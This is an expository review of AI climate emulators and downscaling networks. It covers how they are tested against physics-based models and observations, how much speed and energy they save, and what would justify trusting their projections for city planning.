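Researchers could settle much of this with a physics-based model that has already simulated 10,000 years under fixed conditions. An event with a 1% chance in any year would occur about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10%. They would train an emulator on about 40 of those years, leaving out any that contain such an event, and then have it simulate 10,000 years. If the events appeared at the right frequency, the emulator would have extrapolated successfully. Repeating the test in a warmer climate would show whether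 the result depends on conditions in the training data, and using several separately trained copies of each emulator would show whether it depends on chance in the training.

That test would show whether an emulator reproduces the odds in its reference model. Checking the odds on the real Earth is harder, because AIMIP's test period covers only ten years. One option is to test against ERA5 for 1940–1978, which AIMIP's developers could not use for training. Observations from those decades are sparser, but 39 more years would show much more reliably whether the year-to-year spread is too narrow.

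## Can AI supply reliable local detail?

An engineer can't size a storm drain from the odds for average rain over cells 100 km wide, even if an ensemble gets those odds right. Getting from a global projection to the depth of water in a street takes several more steps, and AI can now do some of them.

### From a global projection to a flooded street

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where errors enter |
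|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | Greenhouse gases and other forcings | Daily weather in cells of 100 to 200 km | Too much or too little warming, misplaced storms |
| Bias correction | Simulated weather, statistics of past observed weather | Weather on the same grid with more realistic statistics | A correction that fits the past may not fit a warmer climate |
| Downscaling | Corrected weather, maps of terrain and coast | Rain, wind or temperature in cells of 2 to 25 km | Extremes that are too weak, details that do not persist from hour to hour |
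| Hazard model | Local weather, data on ground, drains or buildings | Flood depth, heat stress or fire risk | Poor local data, plus every earlier error |

Modellers usually run hazard models offline, meaning after the climate simulation and without affecting it. Besides flood models, Schneider and colleagues mention models of wildfire risk and of the combined effect of storms and heatwaves on infrastructure and vulnerable people.

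The last step can magnify earlier errors. Suppose a city's soil and drains can absorb 80 mm of rain in a day and a storm brings 100 mm. If the downscaled rainfall is 10% too low, the flood model has 10 mm of surplus water instead of 20 mm, so a 10% error in rainfall becomes a 50% error in surplus water.

### Why one coarse map fits many local ones

A grid cell 100 km wide covers about 1,000 cells 3 km wide. If its average rainfall is 10 mm, every small cell may have received 10 mm, or a twentieth of them may have received 200 mm and the rest none. Only the second case is likely to cause a flood. Terrain narrows the possibilities, because mountains force air upward and make rain more likely on some slopes, but a thunderstorm over flat land could form in many places.

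A network that minimises squared error predicts the average of these possibilities, which is light rain everywhere. A generative model instead draws samples, each a different local map that fits the coarse one. Beucler and colleagues write this as

y⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ q(y | x, Z)

where x is the coarse weather, Z is fixed information such as terrain, q is the learned probability distribution and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th sample. The global model does not have to simulate the local hazard itself, as long as it gets the surrounding conditions right.

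The rarest outcomes are still hard to learn. Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *HiRO-ACE*, examined a 3 km simulation in which isolated storms over tropical oceans brought local rain of more than 1,000 mm a day. When rainfall was averaged over 100 km, many of these storms appeared as moderate rain of 100 to 200 mm a day. Only about 0.2% of moderate averages in the tropics contained such an extreme, so a network has few examples to learn from.

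### How CorrDiff adds detail

CorrDiff, a model from NVIDIA and Taiwan's weather agency, is an example of diffusion used for downscaling. Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023) used it to convert ERA5 weather data around Taiwan from a 25 km grid to a 2 km grid in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*. They trained it on three years of hourly output from the agency's regional weather model, which also takes in radar measurements.

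1. *Predict the average.* A first network takes 12 coarse maps, including temperature, wind and water vapour, and predicts the average fine-scale map, μ. It does this for temperature, two wind components and radar reflectivity, which indicates how heavy the rain is.
2. *Calculate what is missing.* During training, the developers subtract μ from the regional model's map. The remainder, r, contains the details that the first network could not predict.
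3. *Learn to remove noise.* They add random noise to r and train a second network to recover r from the noisy version and the coarse maps. The noise varies from barely visible to overwhelming.
4. *Generate a sample.* To downscale new weather, the program starts with pure noise. The second network removes it in about a dozen steps, leaving a plausible r, and the program adds this to μ. Different starting noise gives a different sample.

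The developers first tried to generate the whole map with diffusion, but training was slow and the maps were incoherent. The remainder varies much less than the full map, so it is easier to learn.

CorrDiff was tested on 205 points in time from a year outside the training data. The average of its 32 samples was about as accurate as the first network alone. For the eastward wind, the errors were 1.08 m/s and 1.10 m/s respectively. On a score that also takes the range of samples into account, CorrDiff's error was 0.86 m/s, so almost all of the benefit came from showing a range of outcomes. That range was still too narrow, and the true value often fell outside all 32 samples.

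Typhoons were harder to reproduce. As Typhoon Haikui approached Taiwan in September 2023, winds reached 50 m/s in the regional model, 40 m/s in CorrDiff's output and only 27 m/s in ERA5. CorrDiff also generates each hour separately, so a band of heavy rain may not move realistically from one hour to the next. Flood models need a realistic sequence because a storm that stays over one valley does more damage than one that passes.

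### Why correcting bias is harder

CorrDiff could learn from matching pairs because ERA5 and the regional model described the same weather at the same hour. A climate simulation has no matching observations. For example, ERA5 shows Hurricane Katrina near Florida on 28 August 2005. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) found no hurricane there on the same date in two runs of the climate model CESM2. This is expected, because a climate model produces its own sequence of weather. A network trained to turn those simulated days into the observed one would therefore learn a connection that doesn't exist.

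Bias correction therefore compares the statistics of many days. A widely used method, bias correction and spatial disaggregation (BCSD), adjusts each variable at each place. In a simple form, the corrected value is

ỹ = m_obs + s_obs × (y − m_sim) / s_sim

where y is the simulated value, and m and s are the average and standard deviation in past observations and in the simulation of the same period. Suppose simulated summer days average 30 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, while observed ones average 27 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A simulated day of 34 °C is two standard deviations above average, so the formula changes it to 33 °C.

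The same formula can distort the trend. If the simulated summer warms by 3 °C, the corrected summer warms by 4.5 °C. This is right only if the fault that makes the model's daily temperatures vary too little also makes the model warm too little. Past statistics alone can't establish whether it does.

GenFocal, the system that Wan and colleagues developed at Google, corrects bias and adds detail with two separate networks. The first corrects ten variables together on a 150 km grid. In training, it receives pairs made of a simulated sequence of days, y₀, and an ERA5 sequence, y₁, which need not describe the same weather. It learns the average direction, v, from the simulated sequences towards the real ones at each point along the way. To correct a new simulation, the program follows

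dy/dτ = v(y, τ)

from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Individual pairings are arbitrary, but the averaged directions move the simulated weather as a whole towards the statistics of ERA5.

The second network uses diffusion to turn daily averages on the 150 km grid into two-hourly weather on a 25 km grid. It does train on matching pairs, because the developers made the coarse version by averaging ERA5. It generates several days at once, and the program joins overlapping sections so that a heatwave or hurricane develops continuously. In the North Atlantic, GenFocal produced about as many tropical cyclones as ERA5 contains, although the CESM2 runs had far fewer.

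The correction is essential. When Wan and colleagues left out the first network, the error in average summer temperature across the United States rose from 0.41 to 2.03 °C, and the system generated tropical cyclones over the Sahara.

### HiRO-ACE and cBottle

HiRO-ACE avoids the mismatch by training both stages on output from the same model, the 3 km global model X-SHiELD. A version of ACE2 simulates the weather on a 100 km grid, and a diffusion network called HiRO adds the detail. Its developers could therefore find which stage caused an error by giving HiRO averaged X-SHiELD output instead of ACE2's. In the first version, the threshold for the most extreme millionth of rainfall values was 78% of X-SHiELD's when HiRO used the averaged X-SHiELD output and 73% when it used ACE2's, so most of the shortfall came from HiRO.

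The second version largely corrects this. In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) trained HiRO with much stronger noise, because the heaviest rain lies more than ten standard deviations from the average. They also used separate networks to remove strong and weak noise. This version closely matches X-SHiELD's rain and wind up to the same threshold. But neither stage corrects X-SHiELD's own errors, and HiRO's 3 km training data cover only 2014 to 2022.

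*Climate in a Bottle* (2025) describes cBottle, an AIMIP model that generates coarse global weather and then adds detail down to 5 km. Because it learned from both a reanalysis and a climate simulation, it can also correct bias without further training. Its coarse stage is the weak point for projections because it responded wrongly when the whole ocean warmed.

### Where established methods do better

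Wan and colleagues compared GenFocal with BCSD and with STAR-ESDM, a newer statistical method recommended for the US Fifth National Climate Assessment. They trained the networks on data from 1980–1999 and ran the comparison on US summers in 2010–2019.

| Average error compared with ERA5 | GenFocal | BCSD | STAR-ESDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature, °C | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Average wind speed, m/s | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
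| Average sea-level pressure, Pa | 39.9 | 45.6 | 38.9 |
| Threshold for the windiest 1%, m/s | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Threshold for the highest 1% of pressure, Pa | 78.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Threshold for the highest 1% of relative humidity, percentage points | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Threshold for the highest 1% of heat index, °C | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.52 |

BCSD was best for wind and STAR-ESDM for pressure. Both methods directly adjust the distribution of each variable at each place, and this approach is hard to improve on when a user needs only one variable at one site. But because they treat variables separately, they can combine temperature and moisture in unrealistic ways. Relative humidity and the heat index, which measures how hot humid air feels, both depend on that combination. GenFocal's average error in the number of five-day spells of dangerous heat was 44% smaller than BCSD's and 57%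 smaller than STAR-ESDM's.

The methods also give different predictions of future heat. BCSD and STAR-ESDM predict nearly uniform warming across cities in the western United States. GenFocal predicts less warming in coastal San Diego than in inland Phoenix, as does WRF, a physics-based regional model. GenFocal and WRF both started from CESM2, so their agreement supports the local pattern but is little evidence of whether CESM2 warms by the right amount.

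### Testing against a simulated future

Researchers test how downscaling networks perform in a warmer climate with a pseudo-reality test, in which a detailed simulation stands in for the real world. They train a network on the simulation's past as if it were observed, use it to downscale the future, and compare the result with the simulation's future.

The largest such test comes from CORDEX, an international project that coordinates regional climate modelling. Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, compared 40 versions of 21 machine-learning models in the European Alps, New Zealand and South Africa. Each model received daily temperature, humidity, wind and pressure patterns on a 200 km grid and predicted maximum temperature and rainfall on a 10 km grid. The developers trained each model in two ways:

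- *Past only:* 1961–1980, as if the simulation were the observed record.
- *Past and future:* 1961–1980 and 2080–2099, under high emissions.

The organisers then tested the models on 1981–2000 and 2041–2060 and withheld the correct answers from the developers. The table gives the change between those periods, averaged over each region.

| Change by 2041–2060 | Regional simulation | Trained on the past only | Trained on past and future |
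|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.3 to +2.7 °C | Mostly +1.5 to +2.0 °C | Mostly within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the simulation |
| Wettest day of the year | +7 to +18% | Mostly +2 to +8% | About 5 percentage points higher, but usually still too low |

Nearly all the models trained only on the past therefore underestimated the change in extreme heat, by roughly 0.3 to 0.8 °C. They did worse on rainfall. In South Africa and New Zealand, if the wettest day now brings 100 mm, it would bring about 118 mm in the simulation but only 102 to 108 mm in most of these models. One network, Rossby-UNet, predicted a slight decrease in both regions, and another, ResGAN-v2, predicted too large an increase in South Africa.

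The second training set was also twice as long, which could have helped. But most models did about equally well on 1981–2000 with either training set, so Rampal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the warmer climate in the second set.

That result also shows why a good score on past weather is not enough to judge a model. For temperature, some models trained only on the past ranked high in 1981–2000 and low in 2041–2060, or the reverse. Daily accuracy was misleading too, especially for rain. A version of CorrDiff had one of the smaller daily errors but reproduced rainfall statistics poorly.

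Generative models were clearly better for rain. In South Africa, the typical error in rainfall on the average wettest day was 12.5 mm for the best diffusion model and 75 mm for a simple neural network that gave a single best guess. The advantage was small for temperature, which varies more smoothly.

These conditions were favourable because the organisers made the coarse inputs by averaging the same regional simulation that supplied the correct outputs. In practice, the inputs come from a global model whose weather differs from the regional model's. Rampal and colleagues expect larger errors in that case, and have left testing it, and testing with a different global model, to later work.

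Training the network on a regional model's simulations of the future climate largely solves the problem for heat, but the network, like an emulator, also learns that model's errors. Researchers could use observations to correct the starting climate in the simulations, as long as the correction doesn't alter the change they project.

### What a city planner can use

Downscaled projections can show a planner how heat differs between the coast and inland districts. If the network was also trained on simulations of a warmer climate, they can give a reasonable estimate of how much hotter the hottest days will become under a given global projection. They can also supply realistic storms for testing a drainage plan, even if the odds of those storms are uncertain.

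They are much weaker evidence for how large a storm drain should be. Small drains can overflow after an hour of intense rain, but most current systems predict daily totals. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, point out that short bursts can intensify faster than daily rain as the climate warms. They know of only one study in which a network that derived hourly rain from daily weather reproduced the change in hourly extremes. A planner also can't use a map with 10 km resolution to compare heat in neighbouring streets, because buildings and trees affect heat over distances of less than 100 m. Some networks do predict temperatures at that scale, but they may fail in a city they were not trained on.

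The CORDEX benchmark measured the average wettest day of the year, so it provides little evidence about storms that have a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Generating thousands of local maps does not solve this, because the network may produce such storms too rarely.

Before a city relies on a downscaled product, the supplier should show that it passes these tests:

1. It predicts the quantity the city needs better than a simple method such as BCSD does, judged against weather stations left out of the training.
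2. It reproduces the change in that quantity in a pseudo-reality test at least as warm as the period the city is planning for.
3. It still does so with unprocessed output from several global models, including one it has not seen.
4. Its storms and heatwaves last as long as real ones, and variables such as heat and humidity occur together as often as they should.
5. Its range of samples contains the true value about as often as it should.

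As a final test, the city's engineers would run their flood model twice, once with rain from a detailed regional simulation and once with rain that the network generated from a coarse version of that simulation. If the resulting flood depths differ by more than the safety margin in the drain design, the generated rain is not accurate enough for that design.

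## How much faster and better is AI, and compared with what?

ACE2 simulates about 130 times as many years per day as SHiELD, the physics-based model that supplied some of its training data, and uses about 1/700 of the energy per simulated year. Beucler and colleagues cite these figures, which compare the two models on grids with cells about 100 km wide. The energy figure is an estimate based on running time and the hardware's rated power.

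Modellers who need a faster physics-based model usually widen its grid cells, so a coarser version of SHiELD is also a fair baseline. Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that ACE2 uses only about 25 times less energy than SHiELD on a 400 km grid. But the coarse SHiELD was much worse than ACE2 at reproducing the temperature and rainfall of the 100 km SHiELD. A version of ACE2 trained on a 400 km grid was only slightly less accurate than the original. Emulators probably lose less accuracy on a coarse grid because their training data already include the effects of finer processes.

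### Where the speed comes from

To find out why AI models are faster, Beucler and colleagues compared two physics-based atmosphere models (SCREAM and ICON), two hybrids (CliMA and NeuralGCM) and two emulators (ACE2 and CAMulator). They adjusted each model's speed for how much it calculates:

N = S × v × L / g

where:

- N is the normalised throughput;
- S is the number of simulated years per day;
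- v is the number of quantities that the model steps forward, such as temperature and wind;
- L is the number of vertical layers;
- g is the number of graphics processors or similar chips.

Wider cells and longer time steps also reduce the amount of computation. If two models are equally efficient, N should therefore be proportional to (Δx)²Δt, where Δx is the cell width and Δt the time step.

The following example compares ACE2 with a hypothetical physics-based model that has the same cell width and as many levels as SHiELD. The comparison includes only the four quantities that ACE2 predicts in every layer.

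| | ACE2 | Invented physics-based model | ACE2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated years per day on one chip (S) | 1,500 | 10 | 150 times |
| Quantities (v) | 4 | 4 | |
| Layers (L) | 8 | 79 | |
| Normalised throughput (N) | 48,000 | 3,160 | 15 times |
| Time step | 6 hours | 15 minutes | |
| N divided by time step in hours | 8,000 | 12,640 | 0.6 times |

ACE2 is 150 times faster than the physics-based model in this example, but only because it calculates fewer layers and uses longer time steps. The physics-based model is faster per value calculated.

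The six real models show a similar pattern. When Beucler and colleagues plotted N against cell width alone, the AI models were consistently above the physics-based ones. Including the time step removed most of that gap. The models' average distance from the fitted line fell from 0.81 to 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, and N was almost exactly proportional to (Δx)²Δt.

This explains the speed of AI models but does not make that speed less useful. Physics-based models become unstable if their time steps are too long, so neural networks have an advantage in being able to take six-hour steps. Using fewer layers is more of a compromise. It makes little difference to someone who wants rainfall statistics, but a researcher studying cloud height needs the missing detail.

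The comparison is rough because the published speeds come from different hardware and tests. It also compares mature physics-based code with AI code written mostly for research, and it leaves out physics-based models that do not yet run on graphics processors. A group using one of those models would gain more speed from switching to an emulator than the comparison shows, although part of the gain would come from the new hardware.

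### Adding the cost of training

The comparison also excludes the computing needed to train the AI models and to produce their training data. Training the first version of ACE took about 2.5 days on four A100 graphics processors. Once trained, the emulator could simulate about 800 years a day on one A100, so training it took about as much processor time as using it to simulate 8,000 years.

Producing the training data can take far more computation. For the version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD, Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran SHiELD for about ten years to let the model settle, then twice for 1940–2021, which makes about 174 simulated years in total. The full computation also includes training all four copies of the emulator.

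These figures give a rough estimate of the total energy, measured in multiples of the energy SHiELD uses to simulate one year. The estimate assumes that training each copy of ACE2 took as much energy as using it to simulate 8,000 years, as was the case for the first ACE.

| Years needed | SHiELD alone | ACE2, including training and its data | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 220 | None |
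| 1,000 | 1,000 | 221 | 4.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 234 | 43 times |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 363 | 276 times |

An emulator therefore saves energy only when its users need many more simulated years than its developers had to produce for training. If suitable training data already exist, as with an emulator trained on ERA5, it saves energy after far fewer simulated years.

### Emulating scenarios without simulating weather

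Some users need simulations of many emissions scenarios rather than thousands of years of one climate. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues estimate in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) that simulating one emissions pathway with a standard German climate model would cost about $325,000 on a commercial cloud service. That price would cover five 250-year runs with 100 km grid cells.

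Scenario emulators reduce this cost by going directly from emissions or global warming to climate statistics, such as the average temperature of each region in 2080. The most common method, linear pattern scaling, assumes that local change is proportional to global warming. Lütjens and colleagues used two equations:

T = wx + b

yᵢ = wᵢT + bᵢ

Here x is the total carbon dioxide emitted so far, T is global warming and yᵢ is the change at place i. The coefficients w, b, wᵢ and bᵢ come from fitting straight lines to existing simulations. If wᵢ is 1.5 and bᵢ is zero, global warming of 2 °C means local warming of 3 °C. The method works well for temperature because global warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, and local warming is nearly proportional to global warming.

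### A straight line against deep learning

ClimateBench is a standard test for scenario emulators. Developers train an emulator on simulations of the past and of three future scenarios from one climate model, NorESM2-LM, then use it to predict average conditions for 2080–2100 in a fourth scenario. The fourth scenario's emissions lie between those of the others, so the test mostly measures interpolation.

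In the original ClimateBench test, linear pattern scaling had an unfair advantage because it used the true global temperatures from the test scenario. Later studies described neural networks as the best emulators. Lütjens and colleagues repeated the test with pattern scaling that used only carbon dioxide emissions. They compared its scores with published scores for several other emulators, including ClimaX, a 108-million-parameter network already trained on other climate simulations, and a smaller network called a CNN-LSTM.

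| Normalised error in the regional pattern (lower is better) | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Average precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Heavy precipitation | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 | 9.92 |

Pattern scaling, with about 28,000 parameters, had the lowest error of all the emulators on the first three quantities. ClimaX did better on global average precipitation and on the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on aerosols that pattern scaling ignores. Each method beat the other on six of the 12 ClimateBench scores.

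### How natural fluctuation distorted the scores

The result for precipitation was surprising because precipitation does not respond to warming in a straight line. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that natural fluctuations had put the networks at a disadvantage. ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario. Averaging n independent runs divides the size of the fluctuations by √n, so three runs leave 58% of the original size and fifty leave 14%. Some of the remaining fluctuations last for decades and look like an effect of emissions. A flexible network can learn these chance fluctuations, which a straight line mostly can't fit.

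They tested this with another model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which had simulated each scenario 50 times. They trained pattern scaling and a neural network (a CNN-LSTM) on averages of different numbers of runs, and scored both against the average of all 50. For precipitation, pattern scaling was better with three runs, the methods were about equal with six, and the network was better with more. But the network scored better in at least one random selection of three runs, so the ranking from a benchmark with so few runs can depend partly on chance.

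Even with all 50 runs, the network's regional precipitation error was only slightly lower than pattern scaling's, at 0.0748 mm a day compared with 0.0785, a difference of about 1.4 mm a year. For temperature, pattern scaling was better with any number of runs. With all 50, its error was 0.10 °C and the network's was 0.14 °C. Lütjens and colleagues tested only one fairly simple network in this experiment, so a better one might overtake pattern scaling.

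### Where pattern scaling fails

Pattern scaling estimates local climate from the current level of global warming alone, so it gives the same result whether the world is warming past 1.5 °C or cooling back through it. The two climates differ because the deep ocean responds slowly. *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation* (Womack, Flierl and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of four weaknesses that can affect emulators. The others are missing inputs (such as aerosols over India), overfitting to natural fluctuations, and nonlinear feedbacks (such as melting Arctic ice).

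Response functions address the memory problem by adding up the effects of past forcing:

T(t) = Σ R(t − s) F(s)

where F(s) is the forcing in year s and R(t − s) is how strongly it still affects the climate in year t. In every scenario tested, this approach was more accurate than pattern scaling. But the tests used very simplified climate models, some with only a few boxes to represent the whole Earth.

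Pattern scaling also predicts only an average, so it doesn't show how much hot months differ from ordinary ones. Geogdzhayev, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *An EOF-Based Emulator of Means and Covariances of Monthly Climate Fields*, extended it without a neural network. They described each month's map as a combination of a limited number of spatial patterns, then fitted how the average strengths of these patterns, and the way those strengths vary together, change with global temperature. This gives the variability of monthly temperature or humidity for any region. However, the method needs a large ensemble for training, and the team used 30 runs per scenario.

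Neural networks also have trouble with new scenarios. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, trained three networks on simulations of 1850–2014 and tested them on low-emission and high-emission futures. ClimaX was the most accurate, but its precipitation error was up to 8.4% higher on these futures than on the past. This small increase does not show that the networks can handle new scenarios, because all three were already inaccurate on the past. Their errors were 0.8 to 1.1 on a scale where the best emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3.

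### Designing better training scenarios

Standard scenarios are poor training data because most pollutants rise and fall together in them. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), the MIT group therefore designed new scenarios specifically for training:

1. Choose an arbitrary emissions path, simulate its effect with a simple climate model, and train a small neural network on the result.
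2. Measure the network's error on a set of target scenarios.
3. Apply automatic differentiation to the climate model, the training and the test together, to calculate how a small change in each year's emissions would alter that error.
4. Adjust the emissions to reduce the error, and repeat.

The resulting paths rise and fall abruptly and sometimes include large negative emissions. In the university's press release, *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction* (WebWire), Womack calls them "weird scenarios which look nothing like a realistic future". Like the random carbon dioxide levels used to train ACE2S-SHiELD+, they help a network learn each pollutant's effect.

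A network trained on one optimised scenario had a typical error 53% lower than the same network trained on six standard ones. This figure overstates the method's advantage because the optimisation had used many of the test scenarios as targets. The network still did well on most scenarios kept out of the optimisation, including one in which some air pollution falls while carbon dioxide keeps rising. It did less well when carbon dioxide emissions stopped completely, predicting too low a final temperature. The choice of targets also matters, since optimising for only two idealised experiments produced a typical error almost nine times that of the network trained on standard scenarios.

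The group then ran the optimised carbon dioxide scenarios in a more detailed model, which calculates temperature by latitude. Training on one optimised scenario reduced the error on a separate set of policy scenarios by 27%, and training on two reduced it by 33%. The network trained on the six standard scenarios remained more accurate on those six.

If the method works with a full climate model, developers could simulate one scenario instead of six. This would save about $1.6 million at the cost Lütjens and colleagues estimate. But the simple climate model used to design the scenarios doesn't simulate El Niño or other natural fluctuations. A full model does, so developers might need to run the optimised scenario several times to stop the network from learning chance fluctuations, which would reduce the saving.

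### When a complex model is worth its cost

The choice depends on what the user needs to know:

| What the user needs | Simplest method likely to be adequate |
|---|---|
| Average local warming while emissions keep rising | Linear pattern scaling |
| Average local warming after temperatures peak and fall | Response functions |
| Separate effects of aerosols and greenhouse gases | An emulator trained on scenarios that vary them independently |
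| Variability of monthly temperature | A statistical emulator trained on a large ensemble |
| Thousands of years of daily weather | A time-stepping emulator |
| A few hundred years from a new model, or the effect of a process missing from the training data | A physics-based model |

For average precipitation, a neural network can be slightly more accurate than pattern scaling, but in the MPI-ESM1.2-LR test it needed more than six runs of each scenario. Training the network takes little computing if those runs already exist, but an improvement of 1.4 mm a year is unlikely to justify producing new ones.

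## What would justify trust in an AI climate model?

Nobody can check a projection for 2080 until the 2080s, and by then cities will have built drains and sea walls that depend on it. For now, planners must judge a model indirectly, by whether it matches the past climate, agrees with a trusted physics-based model, obeys known physics or works in a way that scientists understand. An AI model can meet several of these standards and still be wrong about 2080, though it may be good enough for predicting next winter.

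### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm it as a whole. Every model contains simplifications that its developers know to be false, and a good match with one set of observations can lead people to trust unrelated results from the same model. A model is adequate for a purpose if a given type of use is very likely to achieve that purpose.

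The type of use includes who uses the model, how and in what circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their normal method in a climate like today's, would very probably be correct in predicting whether the water will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours. Meeting that standard does not make the model adequate for designing a sea wall for 2080, when the climate will be different.

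Speed can also matter. Parker describes a study of flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta that involved comparing many policies within a five-year programme. The model had to be fast enough for that and accurate enough to rank the policies.

Climate scientists already judge models by whether they suit a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference talk, describes how scientists gave less weight to CMIP6 models that warm too much, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

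This approach is harder to apply when the people who produce a dataset or model don't know who will use it. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) describes this problem for scientific datasets, with an example from research on microbes. Emulators have the same problem, because anyone can download ACE2 and use it for purposes its developers never tested. Developers can state what they have tested, but users still have to check whether those tests cover their purpose.

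### How much a passed test shows

A test is informative if an inadequate model would probably fail it. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | adequate) / P(pass | inadequate)

where the odds are those that the model is adequate. Suppose they start out even and an adequate model has a 95% chance of passing. If the test uses data from the training period, an inadequate model might have a 90% chance of passing too, and a pass raises the probability of adequacy only from 50% to 51%. If an inadequate model has a 20% chance of passing, a pass raises it to 83%.

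If a model was trained on past climate data, reproducing the climate of the same period is therefore only weak evidence that it can be trusted. A failure to reproduce it is stronger evidence of a fault, and several AIMIP models failed in this way on warming trends.

Matching a reference model in a warmer climate is a harder test, provided the developers kept that climate out of the training data. But as Beucler and colleagues point out, it does not test the reference model itself. If the reference model warms by 4 °C where the Earth would warm by 3 °C, an emulator within 0.2 °C of it is still 0.8 to 1.2 °C too warm.

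*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) suggests also comparing an AI model with the whole range of physics-based models. It adds that if the AI model falls outside that range, the physics-based models may be the ones at fault. Most of them, for example, warm the upper tropical air too quickly.

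### Testing physical behaviour

Some tests check a model against known physics and need no observations of the future. The model should not create air or water from nothing, and its air near the ground should rarely hold more water vapour than the temperature allows. For each 1 °C of global warming, water vapour should increase by about 7% and global precipitation by 1 to 2%. The precipitation figure applies to warming caused by greenhouse gases. It is higher when only the ocean is warmed, with carbon dioxide unchanged, because adding carbon dioxide directly reduces precipitation.

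These checks can expose a bad model, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is good. Ullrich and colleagues note that conserving mass and energy puts no useful limit on climate sensitivity, which depends on clouds and other feedbacks. Developers can also build conservation into a model, as ACE2's did for air and water, and then even an inadequate model will pass.

It is harder to design a model to pass tests of the relationships between quantities. The Southern Hemisphere's summer jet stream has moved towards the pole in recent decades. In ERA5 and in physics-based models, the temperature contrast high in the atmosphere between the subtropics and Antarctica has strengthened at the same time. Baxter and colleagues found that ACE2.1 and ArchesWeatherGen reproduced the jet's shift but not the strengthening contrast, a discrepancy that a test of the winds alone would have missed.

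Researchers can also start a model from an artificial state. Ullrich and colleagues started SFNO, an AI weather model, from an atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. SFNO remained stable and produced the expected large-scale wave, but the outlines of continents and mountains soon appeared in its temperature, wind and other fields. All its training data came from an Earth with those continents, and it had no input that would let researchers remove them.

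Another test is to change the air at a single grid point and measure how fast the effect spreads. In six hours, sound travels about 7,300 km and a 100 m/s wind carries moisture about 2,200 km, so any effect beyond those distances would be physically impossible. Physics-based models usually pass because their equations connect each cell to its neighbours, but a neural network can connect distant places in one step. ACE2's correction for air mass would fail a strict version of the test because it adjusts surface pressure everywhere at once, though by a tiny amount.

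AI models can do well on such tests. Ullrich and colleagues describe work by Hakim and Masanam, who tested Pangu-Weather on four artificial problems, including steady heating of the tropics and a developing Atlantic hurricane. Its behaviour agreed with established theory even though the starting states were far outside its training data. This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather did more than memorise past weather, but none of the tests involved a change in greenhouse gases.

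### Does opacity weaken the grounds for trust?

*Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (Kawamleh, 2021) argues that replacing cloud formulas with neural networks makes projections less reliable. The argument is about hybrid models, but it applies even more strongly to emulators.

A conventional formula roughly represents a physical process, so scientists can test its assumptions separately from the model's output. Some formulas, for example, assumed that storm clouds form only in unstable air. Field measurements then found less convection where the air was more unstable, which gave scientists a reason to doubt projections from models that used the assumption. A neural network contains no such stated assumptions. Kawamleh concludes that scientists can judge it mainly by how well its output fits the data, and that this evidence is weaker because training aims to improve the fit. The detailed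 cloud model that supplies the training data has usually also been adjusted to fit observations.

Kawamleh's main example is a 2018 climate model with a neural network for convection, trained on one year of detailed simulations. The model still ran stably when its developers changed sea surface temperatures by up to 3 °C. With a 4 °C change, the tropical rain belt blurred and the stratosphere had large temperature errors. Kawamleh lists three other studies in which learned components also failed outside their training data.

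She considers the objection that a good result for average temperature is real evidence, because modellers adjust other quantities, such as the properties of cloud droplets. She replies that the network was trained on temperature too, so temperature isn't an independent test.

Results since 2021 weaken part of this argument. ACE2S-SHiELD+ has no separate component for radiation, yet it responded correctly when its developers held carbon dioxide fixed or suddenly quadrupled it. Earlier versions had failed because of their training data, so a network does not have to represent each process to get the response right. Researchers can also judge a network by more than its fit to data, since they can change its inputs one at a time or give it artificial problems like those used to test Pangu-Weather. And representing a process does not guarantee accurate results. Kawamleh herself notes that conventional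 formulas for clouds, especially for convection, are the main cause of disagreement between climate models.

But ACE2S-SHiELD+ could learn the separate effects only because SHiELD, a physics-based model, had calculated them. The tests also stayed within the range of ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide levels in the training data. Kawamleh's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. For climates that nobody has observed, some model has to represent the processes, even if that model only supplies the training data.

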